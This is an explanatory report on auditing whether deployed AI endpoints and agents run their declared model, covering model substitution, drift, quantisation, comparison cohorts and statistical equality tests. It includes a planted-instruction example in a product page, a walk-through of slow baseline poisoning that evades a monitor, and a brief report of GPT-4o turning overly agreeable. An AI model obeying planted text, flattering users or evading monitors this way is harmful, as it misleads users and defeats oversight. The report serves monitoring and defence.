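# Checking whether a deployed AI system still behaves like the model it is declared to be

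## The declared model, the running system and three ways they come apart

A large language model is a program that continues text, and its output depends on billions of stored numbers called weights. Most people don't run the program themselves but send requests to a company that does, and they know the model by a name such as GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They know from the name which model they should be getting, but an ordinary answer doesn't confirm that they got it. A growing number of researchers are studying how far an outsider can check this by collecting a system's answers or actions and comparing them with those of a reference group that goes by the same name.

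Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a security report on ordinary software concerns a fixed version, and anyone can check a copy against it with a hash, a short string computed from the file. A model name instead refers to a service that assembles its configuration when a request arrives. The configuration they describe includes the model weights, one or more system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's message), document retrieval, filters against misuse, sampling settings, hardware and serving software. Providers change these on their own schedules, often without changing the name.

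The *declared identity* of a system is the model, version and configuration its provider or operator claims to run, plus any alternatives the claim allows.

### From request to answer

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent and declares it as model A. A customer asks where her refund is. Her message first reaches the *harness*, the software around the model, which here belongs to the shop. The harness combines the shop's system prompt, the conversation so far, notes from memory, perhaps a page of refund policy, and descriptions of the tools the model may use, such as an order lookup. It sends all of this to an *endpoint*, the network address of the hosted model. The provider may add its own instructions before a machine runs the weights and returns text. If the text requests an order lookup, the harness performs it and sends the result back for another round. The loop ends when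 the model writes a reply to the customer. A *trajectory* is the ordered record of the whole run, including messages, tool calls, results and changes.

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement for coding agents. The harness runs on the developer's computer, so she can inspect it and keep it fixed. But she can't see which model is behind the endpoint, and a provider, a reseller or a compromised router may send successive calls within one run to different models. The shop's customer is worse off because she controls neither the harness nor the model.

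### Why the same question gets different answers

A model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens the probabilities when low and flattens them when high. The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy support agent with four possible next steps, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

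| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask for clarification | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 2.0 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% |

At temperature 1, the agent looks up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and refuses in about 2, even though the system hasn't changed. Each drawn token becomes part of the input for the next step, so an early difference can grow. The agent may call the lookup tool and read a result in one run, but hand the case to a human and stop in another. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token, the output of hosted models varies a little. In Thinking Machines' September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different completions because server load varied.

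The behaviour of a configuration on a prompt $x$ is a probability distribution $P(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$, and any single answer is one draw from it. A single refusal therefore gives the shop almost no information about that distribution. The table also shows that two systems with the same weights can behave differently. The scores are the same in every row, as they would be for identical weights, but the escalation rate roughly triples from the top row to the bottom.

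### Three changes

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a triple $(M, \Sigma, P)$: the model $M$, the external state $\Sigma$ that the operator supplies (persona, memories, standing rules), and the interaction protocol $P$ (the task and the prompt format). Separating these makes it easier to say where a change has happened.

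*Model substitution* replaces $M$ with a model that the declared identity does not allow. Wang and colleagues define a claim $c$ as authorising a set of models $\mathcal{M}(c)$, which may be one exact version or a documented group of aliases, and any call to a model outside $\mathcal{M}(c)$ is a violation. In the shop's case, the provider might bill every request as model A but send one in ten to a smaller and cheaper model B, so that customers as a group see the mixture $0.9\,P_A + 0.1\,P_B$. Model B need not be worse. Wang and colleagues call a substitution a "consumer downgrade" only where a contract, a product tier or some similar ranking places the served model lower, and they do not accept a lower token price as proof.

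*Fine-tuning drift* is a change in behaviour caused by further training of the declared model. The training changes the weights of $M$ but does not replace $M$ with another model. Suppose the provider trains model A on a year of the shop's chats, in which staff rejected most late refund claims. The agent now rejects claims that it used to pass to a human.

*Injected instructions* are instructions that come from neither the declared configuration nor the user. They can be in the system prompt, the memory or material the system reads, and they do not change the weights. For example, a seller on the shop's site might hide a line in a product description that tells AI assistants to recommend an extended warranty. The agent reads the page during a lookup and recommends the warranty. If the shop deletes the line and the agent's memory holds no copy of it, the old behaviour should return.

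The three definitions depend on different facts. Substitution depends on which model answered, so it is still substitution if B answers every question as A would. Drift depends on behaviour, so further training that does not change behaviour is not drift. Injection depends on where the words in the input came from. An auditor who observes only behaviour may be unable to tell the three apart, because a swapped model, a retrained one or a planted instruction could each cause a sudden run of refused refunds.

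Researchers often use broader categories. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, count a fine-tuned variant of the declared model as a possible substitute. This is reasonable when the declaration names exact weights, because serving a retrained copy then violates the declaration and is both drift and substitution. The distinction is still useful because the shop would need to respond quite differently to a provider that swaps models than to a product page that needs cleaning.

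### Changes that need involve no fault

Many changes to a hosted system have ordinary causes. Ristea and Mavroudis mention maintenance, safety improvements, capacity management and staged rollouts, none of which implies deception or negligence.

*Quantisation*, which means storing the weights at lower precision, is the most contested case. Models commonly use 16 bits per weight (the formats BF16 and FP16). At 8 bits (INT8 or FP8) a model with 70 billion weights shrinks from about 140 gigabytes to 70, and at 4 bits to 35, so it needs less hardware. The rounding slightly changes the scores and therefore the probabilities. The loss of ability seems to vary. Cai and colleagues measured Llama-3-70B-Instruct at 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its FP8 version at 77.8%. The 8-billion-weight model of the same family fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a set of mathematics problems, though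 over only four runs.

Whether a quantised copy counts as the declared model depends on what the provider declared, so observing the copy's behaviour cannot settle the question. An 8-bit copy breaks a promise of 16-bit weights, but if the provider promised nothing about precision, the auditor has to decide which precisions to accept and should do so before collecting any data. Cai and colleagues treat a quantised copy as a substitute for the declared model. *API-TAIL* (2026), which introduces an audit for hosted models, classes endpoints that advertise BF16, FP16 or FP8 weights as plainly honest, provided that they meet its other conditions. It analyses endpoints with 4-bit weights separately.

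Changing only the number or version of the graphics processors can also significantly change a model's responses, according to the 2025 paper *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

In a disclosed update, the operator changes the model and says so, but behaviour may shift just as far as in a secret swap. Kang and colleagues moved one persona, memory and set of rules between three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and ran 5,760 compliance tests, in which a simulated manager or colleague presses the agent to break a rule. Some moves changed the agent's decisions by more than the variation between repeated runs of the same configuration, and others did not. When asked beforehand, every model answered that it would comply. After a disclosed update the declared identity is the new one, so an auditor who compares the system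 with the old model will raise unnecessary alarms.

Routine changes may be almost constant. Ristea and Mavroudis tracked a label that OpenAI returned with its answers and documented as identifying its server configuration. Between March and May 2026, they sent one fixed prompt, with fixed settings, 11,600 times to each of six model names. They counted between 37 and 223 different labels per name, and no label appeared on more than 18.8% of the answers from any one name. The six names included dated versions that researchers widely treat as stable. OpenAI has not documented exactly what the label covers, so the counts are evidence that something in the serving setup changed often, but not that the answers changed.

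### What an auditor can see

An auditor with the least access can only send the system a *probe*, a prompt or task chosen to measure it, and read the text it returns. This is enough for some methods. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses single-token answers to build a *behavioural fingerprint*, a set of measurements that is stable for one model and differs between models.

Some endpoints also return *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens. In Hydari and Iqbal's example at temperature 1, the token for looking up the order would come with the value −0.45, the logarithm of 0.64. One request therefore lets the auditor calculate a probability that would take hundreds of draws to estimate from text alone. In March 2025 Cai and colleagues found that seven of eleven providers returned log probabilities in some form, from a single token to the top twenty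 candidates, but a provider can withdraw the feature at will.

Agents make tool calls and receive results. Wang and colleagues record messages, actions, tool results, file changes and the final response on the user's side of the endpoint, without using weights, log probabilities or the provider's logs.

Anyone who hosts the model can also inspect its internal states, meaning the weights and the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. They can check for a swap by hashing the weights instead of inferring it from behaviour, but a planted instruction would leave the hash unchanged.

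A method may require much more access to the reference than to the audited system. *API-TAIL* needs only text from the endpoint, but to score that text the auditor needs the declared model's weights on her own machine, which she normally can't get unless the model is open-weight.

### The vocabulary of testing

Suppose a prompt asks for one word, "heads" or "tails", and a trusted copy of model A gives each answer half the time. An auditor sends the prompt to the shop's endpoint 20 times and gets "heads" 16 times.

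The *null hypothesis* is that the endpoint, like the declared model, answers "heads" with probability one half. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one. If 16 of 20 answers are the same word, the p-value is about 0.012, so an endpoint that matches the declared model would give a result at least this lopsided about 1.2% of the time. People often misread this as a 1.2% chance that the endpoint matches the declared model.

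To reach a yes-or-no verdict, the auditor needs a rule fixed in advance, such as raising the alarm at 15 or more of either word. The *false alarm rate* is the probability that the test reports a difference when there is none, here 4.1%. *Power* is the probability that the test reports a difference of a given size when there is one. This rule has 80% power against a substitute that answers "heads" 80% of the time, but only 13% against one that answers "heads" 60% of the time, so the absence of an alarm would be weak evidence that the second kind of substitute is not there. Asking 100 questions and raising the alarm at 61 or more of either word increases that 13% to 46%, with a false alarm rate of 3.5%.

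Real tests replace the coin with whole answers. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, take as their null hypothesis that the endpoint and the reference model have the same distribution of answers on every prompt, given the same sampling settings:

$$H_0:\; P_{\text{endpoint}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{reference}}(y \mid x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

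The alternative hypothesis is that the declared model and the running system differ on at least one prompt. It is meant to cover quantisation, fine-tuning, prompt injection and full replacement, so when a test rejects the null hypothesis, the auditor learns that something differs but not what.

Exact equality with one reference is also stricter than most auditors want, because an honest endpoint that runs at another temperature fails it. *API-TAIL* therefore uses a composite null hypothesis: the endpoint counts as honest if any configuration in a set of legitimate ones could have produced its answers. Tolerance of this kind can cost power, so the two rates belong together. Across 26 plainly honest endpoints the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. With 200 requests, and a cheaper model answering a tenth of them, power ranged from 33% to 100% across the four main pairings of model and request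 type. (A test that never raised an alarm would have a perfect false alarm rate.)

Every comparison of behaviour needs a standard. In the coin example, it was the figure of one half, which came from a trusted copy of model A. Zhu and colleagues sample a reference distribution from a local copy of the declared model and compare each answer with it. Wang and colleagues use an "enrollment set", a collection of clean runs gathered separately for each harness. Other work uses the term "peer group". The rest of this report uses *cohort* to mean the reference group whose behaviour represents the declared identity, whether that is a trusted copy, the system's own past or other systems that declare the same identity.

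## Choosing the group a system is compared with

### What a declared name fixes

Before choosing a cohort, an auditor has to know what the declaration commits the provider to, and a model name commits it to less than most people assume. Ristea and Mavroudis separate the name, which they call an *identifier*, from the configuration that answers a particular request, which is what the identifier *resolves* to. They write $r(i;c)$ for the configuration that identifier $i$ reaches in context $c$. The context can include the time, the user, the region, the account tier and the route a request takes through the provider's machines. An identifier has *referential stability* over a set of contexts $C$ if it reaches one and the same configuration $s$ in all of them:

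$$\text{stable}(r,i,C) \iff r(i;c)=s \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

A name can therefore be stable for one purpose but not another. The shop's model may stay the same all week for European customers while the provider tests a new version on a few American accounts. Ristea and Mavroudis count a name as unstable only if it reaches "materially different" configurations, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

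Programmers track versions of code with Git, which can identify a version by a branch name, a tag or a commit hash. A branch name moves to each new version by design. A tag marks one release, but only by convention, and people can move it. Git computes a commit hash from the content itself, so the hash can't point to anything else. No model name works like a commit hash. "gpt-4o" works like a branch, and a dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" works like a tag. If a shop declares "gpt-4o", an auditor should accept any snapshot that OpenAI documents under that name. If the shop declares the dated version, the auditor should accept only that snapshot.

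Ristea and Mavroudis recount that in April 2025 a training update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The name GPT-4o stayed the same, so researchers who had evaluated the model a few days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In "version drift", the provider keeps the model but changes how it is delivered, for example its safety filters or default settings. In "product drift", the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. In both cases the auditor uses the same name and can't tell from the response that anything has changed.

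### OpenAI's configuration label

Some providers return extra information that might fill the gap. The most detailed that Ristea and Mavroudis found is `system_fingerprint`, the OpenAI label mentioned earlier. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI models on its cloud, tells developers to use this field to monitor backend changes.

Over two months, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these labels in batches of 100 identical requests, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed (the number that starts the random draws). Every request came from the same American account and network address. Only the timing of the requests varied on their side, so they attribute the variation in the labels to OpenAI's side.

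| Model name | Share of the commonest label | Different labels |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

If label $k$ has share $p_k$, two answers picked at random have the same label with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, which can't exceed the largest share. So even for the steadiest of the six names, at least 81% of such pairs would have different labels. An auditor who treated every changed label as a warning would raise an alarm for most comparisons.

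The set of labels returned under a name can still help an auditor tell which snapshot the name leads to, provided that the auditor trusts OpenAI to report the labels honestly. The names gpt-4o and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 shared 121 labels, or 94% of those seen under the dated name. This fits with the short name leading to that snapshot at the time, according to OpenAI's documentation. The short name gpt-4.1 and its dated version overlapped similarly, and no other pair of names shared any labels. A user had noticed the pattern on a much smaller scale in the forum post *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, where four requests to gpt-3.5-turbo returned two labels that both also appeared under a dated name.

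A changed label points to a change in the serving setup. It doesn't show that the answers changed, and Ristea and Mavroudis did not compare them. They conclude that none of the six names is stable enough to serve as a reference, which is fair if it applies only to the label. But their definition of instability requires a material difference between configurations, and the study doesn't establish one.

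A difference in behaviour between labels may also come from the test conditions rather than the configuration. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano answered under three labels and showed the measured behaviour at rates of 33.4%, 36.7% and 80.5%. The test conditions differed between labels, and that could account for the whole gap.

OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer interface, so auditors can't rely on it. The study is still relevant to choosing a cohort. If an honest endpoint moves through dozens of serving states, a reference collected in one afternoon may cover only a few of them, and the auditor may then mistake an ordinary state the next day for a departure from the declared model.

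### Three possible cohorts

A *trusted copy* is a copy of the declared model that the auditor runs herself. It is the only cohort that doesn't depend on anybody else's honesty, and it can reveal a swap that took place before the auditor knew of the endpoint. It is normally available only for open-weight models. It also differs from the endpoint in ways unrelated to which model is running, because the auditor probably has different hardware and serving software and doesn't know what instructions the provider adds. *API-TAIL* deals with this by accepting a set of legitimate configurations. A trusted copy can't reveal a fault in the declared model itself, because the copy has the same fault. The auditor also has to replace the copy after every announced update.

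Comparing an endpoint with *its own past* doesn't require access to the model's weights. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) defines an endpoint as stable if its answers to a fixed set of prompts, under fixed user-visible settings, keep the same distribution. Each measurement takes 800 requests of a few tokens each, and the method produces a log of changes and the stable periods between them. For agents, Amazon Web Services recommends collecting two to four weeks of measurements, such as tool choices and the rate of escalation to humans, before looking for anomalies.

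Comparing an endpoint with its own history treats whatever it was doing at the start as normal. If the provider swapped the model before the baseline began, the history contains only the substitute, and the comparison can't reveal the swap. An auditor who started a baseline while the overly agreeable version of GPT-4o was live would have recorded excessive agreement as normal and flagged the repair as a deviation.

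Even with a good starting point, an auditor who tracks only one overall score could miss a change in behavior. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of the measured bias fell by half, while a closely related one did not move, in a Claude model whose weights and configuration Anthropic documents as fixed. A history should therefore hold several separate measurements.

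*Other systems that declare the same identity* can be other companies that host the same open-weight model, or other agents in one organisation's fleet. Comparing a system with these peers can reveal a deviation on the first day, without a record of past behaviour or a copy of the weights. The comparison works well for problems that affect only one system, such as a reseller that serves a cheaper model or an agent with a planted line in its memory. But it can't reveal a change that is common to all of them. If every agent uses one endpoint and the provider swaps the model there, the agents will still behave alike.

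Comparing a system with its peers can also flag the wrong system. Ristea and Mavroudis list staged rollouts, regional versions and A/B tests (trials in which a provider serves different versions to different users) as normal reasons why one name can lead to several configurations. The first agents to receive an announced update will stand out from the rest even though nothing is wrong with them.

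### AEBA, a proposal for comparing agents with their peers

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) is a detailed proposal for comparing an AI agent with both its own past behaviour and a group of peers. Raza Sharif, the founder of the security company CyberSecAI, bases it on software that learns the normal habits of a company's employees and reports departures from them.

The software that runs the agent writes a record of each action, such as a tool call or a payment, and signs it with a cryptographic key. Each record carries a sequence number and a hash of the previous record, so that deletions and alterations can be detected. A second program checks the signatures, and a third, the analyser, builds two baselines for each agent. The short-term baseline covers a rolling window, for which Sharif recommends 24 hours, and the long-term baseline covers a reference window of 90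 days. The analyser must compare new behaviour with both. A minimal baseline includes the rate of actions, the mix of action types, the number of different tools, the cost per task, how concentrated payments are among recipients, and, where it applies, the usual hours of operation.

Sharif also requires a recognised authority to sign a statement that lists a peer group's members, its purpose and the period for which the statement is valid. This is meant to prevent an agent from falsely claiming to belong to a group with looser standards so that its behaviour looks normal. The analyser must verify the statement, and the authority can revoke it. The signature proves that the authority placed the agent in the group, but not that the agent runs any particular model. Sharif's peers share a purpose, deployment, framework or role, so they would form a cohort in the sense used here only if the authority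 also required them to declare the same identity.

The analyser then gives each action a deviation score from 0 (identical to the baseline) to 1 (the largest deviation seen during the baseline window). The score combines four weighted components: the rate of actions, the mix of action types, the likelihood of the chosen tool, and agreement with the peers. Sharif leaves the weights to whoever builds the system. Suppose an action scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on the first three components and 0.9 on the last. With equal weights, the total is about 0.38. If the peer component has a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the total is 0.69. Scores from implementations with different weights are therefore not comparable. Sharif also gives no false alarm rate for any threshold.

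When someone makes a legitimate change, such as deploying new code, updating a dependency or changing the model version, the software must emit a signed deployment event. An abrupt shift in behaviour with no such event before it counts as suspicious. This is a sensible way to keep announced updates from raising alarms, but it works best when the same organisation runs both the agent and the model. An organisation that uses another provider's model can't sign for changes at the provider's endpoint that nobody told it about, so the provider's routine maintenance and a secret swap would both appear as shifts without an event. A dishonest operator could also sign a harmless-sounding event just before a swap.

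In *baseline poisoning*, the gradual version of the problem, an attacker changes an agent's behaviour in steps too small to notice, until the baseline includes the change and harmful behaviour looks normal. Suppose the shop's agent rejects 10% of refund claims, and an attacker raises this by half a percentage point a day. On day 20 the rate is 20%. The short-term baseline, the previous day's rate, is 19.5%, so the comparison shows almost no change. The long-term baseline, the average over the previous 90 days, is still only about 11%, about nine points lower. Sharif treats a large gap between the two baselines as a warning in itself and adds the peer group as an independent check.

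An attacker who changes the behaviour more slowly might still succeed. Sharif doesn't specify whether the 90-day window moves forward with time. If it does, and the rate rises by only 0.05 points a day, the gap between today's rate and the 90-day average levels off at about 2.3 points, however much the rate eventually rises. A reference fixed at a trusted date would catch this, but it would also flag every legitimate change since then. Comparison with the peers would catch it too, unless the attacker is changing all of them together.

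Sharif concedes that AEBA can't detect an agent that is malicious from the start and never leaves its baseline. The minimal measurements also leave out the wording of answers, so a substitute model that called the same tools at the same rate and cost could go unnoticed.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The first version appeared on 15 April 2026 as an individual draft and was due to expire on 17 October 2026. In July the draft had no publication stream or responsible director listed in the task force's public record. On 26 August 2026 Sharif submitted a successor that describes the same mechanisms and expires on 27 February 2027.

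Nobody seems to have published a test of AEBA. Both versions work through one invented attack, in which an agent that usually makes payments of around $40 suddenly makes repeated attempts over 30 seconds to send $5,000 to a new recipient. Almost any monitoring system should detect that. Sharif's promotional post *AEBA* describes a commercial product and offers demonstrations on synthetic data under a confidentiality agreement, but gives no detection or false alarm rates. For now, AEBA is best treated as a careful list of what such a system would need.

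### Matching on task and harness

A system's peers may share its purpose but run different models. They may also share its declared model but do quite different work, which can easily hide differences in behavior caused by the model. In *Taxi*, Dar (2026) studied four agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. All four used the same harness and judged whether the same 2,737 warnings from software that scans code for security flaws were real, for a total of 10,515 runs.

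Dar sorted the steps of each run into kinds of behaviour, such as reading the flagged code or tracing where data comes from, and compared runs by cosine similarity. If $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the numbers of steps of kind $k$ in two runs, the similarity is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

The similarity between two runs is 1 if they have the same proportions of each kind of action and 0 if they have no kind in common. For example, a run with three reads and one search has a similarity of 0.6 to a run with one read and three searches.

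Runs of two different models on the same warning had an average similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.29 for runs of one model on two different warnings and 0.23 for unrelated runs. Sharing a model thus raised the similarity by 0.06 over unrelated runs, and sharing a task raised it by 0.35. An auditor who compared agents by their mix of actions without accounting for their tasks would mostly detect differences in the tasks.

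This result comes from one benchmark with one harness and runs of at most 20 steps, and Dar didn't set out to identify models. The models did differ in other measurements. About half of Claude's failed tool calls were searches that found nothing, while the Gemini models mostly ran into file-size limits and missing paths. Identification may therefore still be possible, but the result does mean that the auditor should hold the task fixed.

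Simple rates have the same problem. Suppose every one of the shop's agents refuses 5% of order questions and 40% of late refund claims. An agent that receives nine order questions for every late refund claim refuses 8.5% of requests overall, while an agent that receives equal numbers of each refuses 22.5%. The second rate is more than twice the first only because the agents receive different mixes of requests. The auditor can avoid this problem by sending both agents the same probes, or by comparing them separately on each kind of request.

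The systems being compared should also use the same harness. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a model paired with a harness, and maps these pairs by the probability each assigns to the same recorded actions. Adding a component to the harness moves an agent on the map. The shifts from several components roughly add up, so an auditor could try to subtract the effect of a different harness instead of matching it, but the accuracy varied with the component and the environment. The results also show that comparing agents by success rate alone can miss differences in behavior. In one household task, eleven models all succeeded, but some used a short sequence of actions and others a longer one.

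A mismatched harness matters less when the difference between the models is large. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), versions of several language models reviewed the same scientific papers under various prompts and client programs. Changing the prompt or client moved the share of papers that any one model accepted by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between older and newer versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. With the task held fixed, a version change of that size was visible through any of these harnesses. A smaller change might not be, and a 25-point shift from the client alone would be enough to cast suspicion on a system that is running its declared model. The harness also affected some models more than others. When a one-line prompt replaced the long system prompt of the Claude Code client, the acceptance rate of Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 57%, but none of the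 24 ratings from Opus 5.5 changed, so no fixed correction would have worked for both. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by collecting separate reference runs for each harness.

### Twenty agents that declare one model

Suppose a retailer runs 20 customer-service agents, all declared to be model A and all using the same harness. In January an auditor sends each agent the same late refund claim 100 times and counts how often it hands the claim to a human. A trusted copy of model A does so 30% of the time. Chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 4.6 hand-offs per 100 claims, so most agents that really run model A should hand off between 21 and 39.

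Nineteen of the 20 agents hand over about as many claims as the trusted copy. Agent 7 hands over only 8, nearly five standard deviations below it. With 20 agents, a gap of two standard deviations would mean little, since at least one honest agent would show a gap that large about 60% of the time, but a gap of nearly five is very unlikely to arise by chance. The auditor also compares each agent with the median of the other 19, and again only agent 7 stands out. Comparing agent 7 with its own past doesn't reveal the problem, because it was already behaving this way when the auditor began the baseline in January.

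In February the provider swaps the model behind all 20 agents, and each of them now hands over about 8 claims in 100.

| | Trusted copy | Own past | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: agent 7 deviates | flags agent 7 | flags nobody | flags agent 7 |
| February: all 20 deviate | flags all 20 | flags 19, but not agent 7 | flags nobody |

Agent 7 now looks normal compared with both its peers and its own past. Without the trusted copy, the auditor might well close the January case on agent 7, even though it was the only agent that had been wrong from the start.

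If the swap had reached the agents a few at a time, the median would have dropped to about 8 claims once 12 of the 20 agents were each handing over about that many. The eight agents still running model A would then have been the outliers. Comparing agents with their peers shows only which behavior is common, so the auditor needs a trusted copy of the declared model, or a dated record of its behavior, to know which group matches the declaration.

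If model A is closed, she probably has no trusted copy. Comparing each agent with its peers and with its own past would still have caught both events. The peer comparison would have caught agent 7 in January, and the comparison with past behavior would have caught the other 19 in February. Neither would help if the provider had made the swap in December, before the baseline began, because all 20 agents would then have matched each other and their own records from the first day.

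## Testing whether two systems give the same distribution of answers

After choosing a cohort, the auditor needs a rule for deciding whether the endpoint behaves like the cohort. The two behave equally over a set of prompts if, for every prompt in the set, they give each possible answer with the same probability. The verdict covers only those prompts, so a test made up of arithmetic questions would miss a difference in how the two answer medical questions.

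Suppose the auditor asks both systems to pick a number from 1 to 10. She collects 100 answers from each and finds that the reference picked "7" 60 times and the endpoint 50 times. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error:

$$z=\frac{0.60-0.50}{\sqrt{0.55\times 0.45\times\left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}\right)}}\approx 1.4$$

The 0.55 is the share of "7" among all 200 answers. Two systems with the same distribution would show a gap at least this large about 16% of the time, so she can't conclude much. If she collects 400 answers from each and the shares stay the same, $z$ rises to about 2.8, and two systems with the same distribution would show a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

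### Exact equality and tolerated differences

More data also makes harmless differences detectable. If the endpoint picks "7" 59% of the time instead of 60%, a difference few customers would care about, the expected $z$ is about 0.14 with 100 answers from each system and about 2.9 with 40,000 from each. An exact test, whose null hypothesis is perfect equality, will reject that hypothesis for any real difference it can measure once the sample is large enough.

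The auditor can instead choose a distance $d$ between distributions and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and test a weaker null hypothesis:

$$H_0:\; d(P_{\text{reference}},P_{\text{endpoint}})\le\varepsilon$$

Suppose she tolerates a gap of five points in the share of "7". The observed gap of ten points exceeds that limit by only five, so 400 answers from each system give a $z$ of about 1.4. She needs about 1,600 from each to raise $z$ back to 2.9.

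Tolerance also lets a dishonest provider send some requests to a different model. Suppose a cheap model picks "7" only 10% of the time, and the provider sends it one request in ten. The endpoint's share of "7" falls from 60% to 55%, which is exactly at the limit, so the endpoint still passes. The test measures only the distance between averages, which can be the same whether every answer shifts slightly or a few are replaced completely.

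### Model Equality Testing

Most answers are longer than one number. A 50-token text has so many possible versions that the auditor may never see the same one twice, so counting how often each answer appears is useless. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) instead measures how similar the answers are to each other.

The auditor sends the same prompts to both systems with the same settings and collects several answers to each. She then measures the average resemblance between two reference answers to the same prompt, between two endpoint answers, and between one answer from each. If the distributions are equal, a mixed pair should be as alike as a pair from a single system. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures how far this fails:

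$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\;y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the answer distributions of the reference and the endpoint on one prompt, and the auditor averages the result over prompts. The function $k$, called a *kernel*, scores the resemblance of two answers. Gao and colleagues mainly use a kernel related to the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two texts have the same token:

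$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

$L$ is the maximum length, and a filler token pads shorter answers.

For one-token answers, the kernel is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Suppose both systems answer only "7" or "3", and the reference answers "7" 60% of the time while the endpoint does so 50% of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.52, two endpoint answers with probability 0.5, and one answer from each system with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.52 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.02. It would be zero if both systems answered "7" equally often.

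The Hamming kernel takes little compute but can miss differences in how words are combined. If one system answers "red cat" or "blue dog", each half the time, and another answers "red dog" or "blue cat", each half the time, their MMD is zero even though they never give the same answer, because each word is equally common at each position in both systems. Other kernels avoid this problem but need far more data. Gao and colleagues found the Hamming kernel the most sensitive of those they tried.

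The MMD estimated from a finite sample will usually differ from zero even if the two systems are equal, so the auditor needs to know how large it can get by chance. In a *permutation test*, she pools the answers from both systems, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the MMD. The new groups ignore which system gave each answer, so any difference between them is due to chance. She repeats this many times, and the p-value is roughly the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the original. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles reach it, the p-value is about 0.012. An auditor with a local copy can also draw fresh pairs of samples from it and calculate the MMD between them, as Gao and colleagues did in their main simulations.

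Their simulations used 25 passages from Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue, with an average of ten answers per passage from each system. Against copies that were quantised or carried a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text), the median power was 77.4%. Many endpoints return plain text rather than tokens, and the auditor must then compare character by character, which is harder. With Llama-3.1 8B as the reference and a false alarm rate of 5%, the power in that setting was:

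| What the endpoint ran instead | Power |
|---|---|
| The same model at 8 bits | 7% |
| The same model with a watermark | 32% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% |
| Llama-3 8B, the previous version | 76% |
| The same model at 4 bits | 100% |
| Llama-3 70B, OLMo 7B or GPT-4o-mini | 100% |

The test flagged the 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, close to the rate at which it would flag an honest endpoint. It detected 4-bit weights more often than it detected a model almost nine times the size, so its power doesn't reflect how serious a customer would consider the change. The test also detected further training on 1,000 examples, with power above 50% after a single pass through the data, even when the model had trained on code and the test used Wikipedia passages.

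Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints that nine providers ran for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, so an endpoint counted as different only if it differed from both versions. They ran each test ten times, and an endpoint failed if at least half of the runs rejected it.

Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Perplexity failed with all four models and Amazon with three, while Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.) Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But Perplexity's answers varied less than the reference's, which a different sampling setting could cause, so the result doesn't show that Perplexity served another model. These results are two years old, and the providers may have changed their services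 since.

### The rank-based uniformity test

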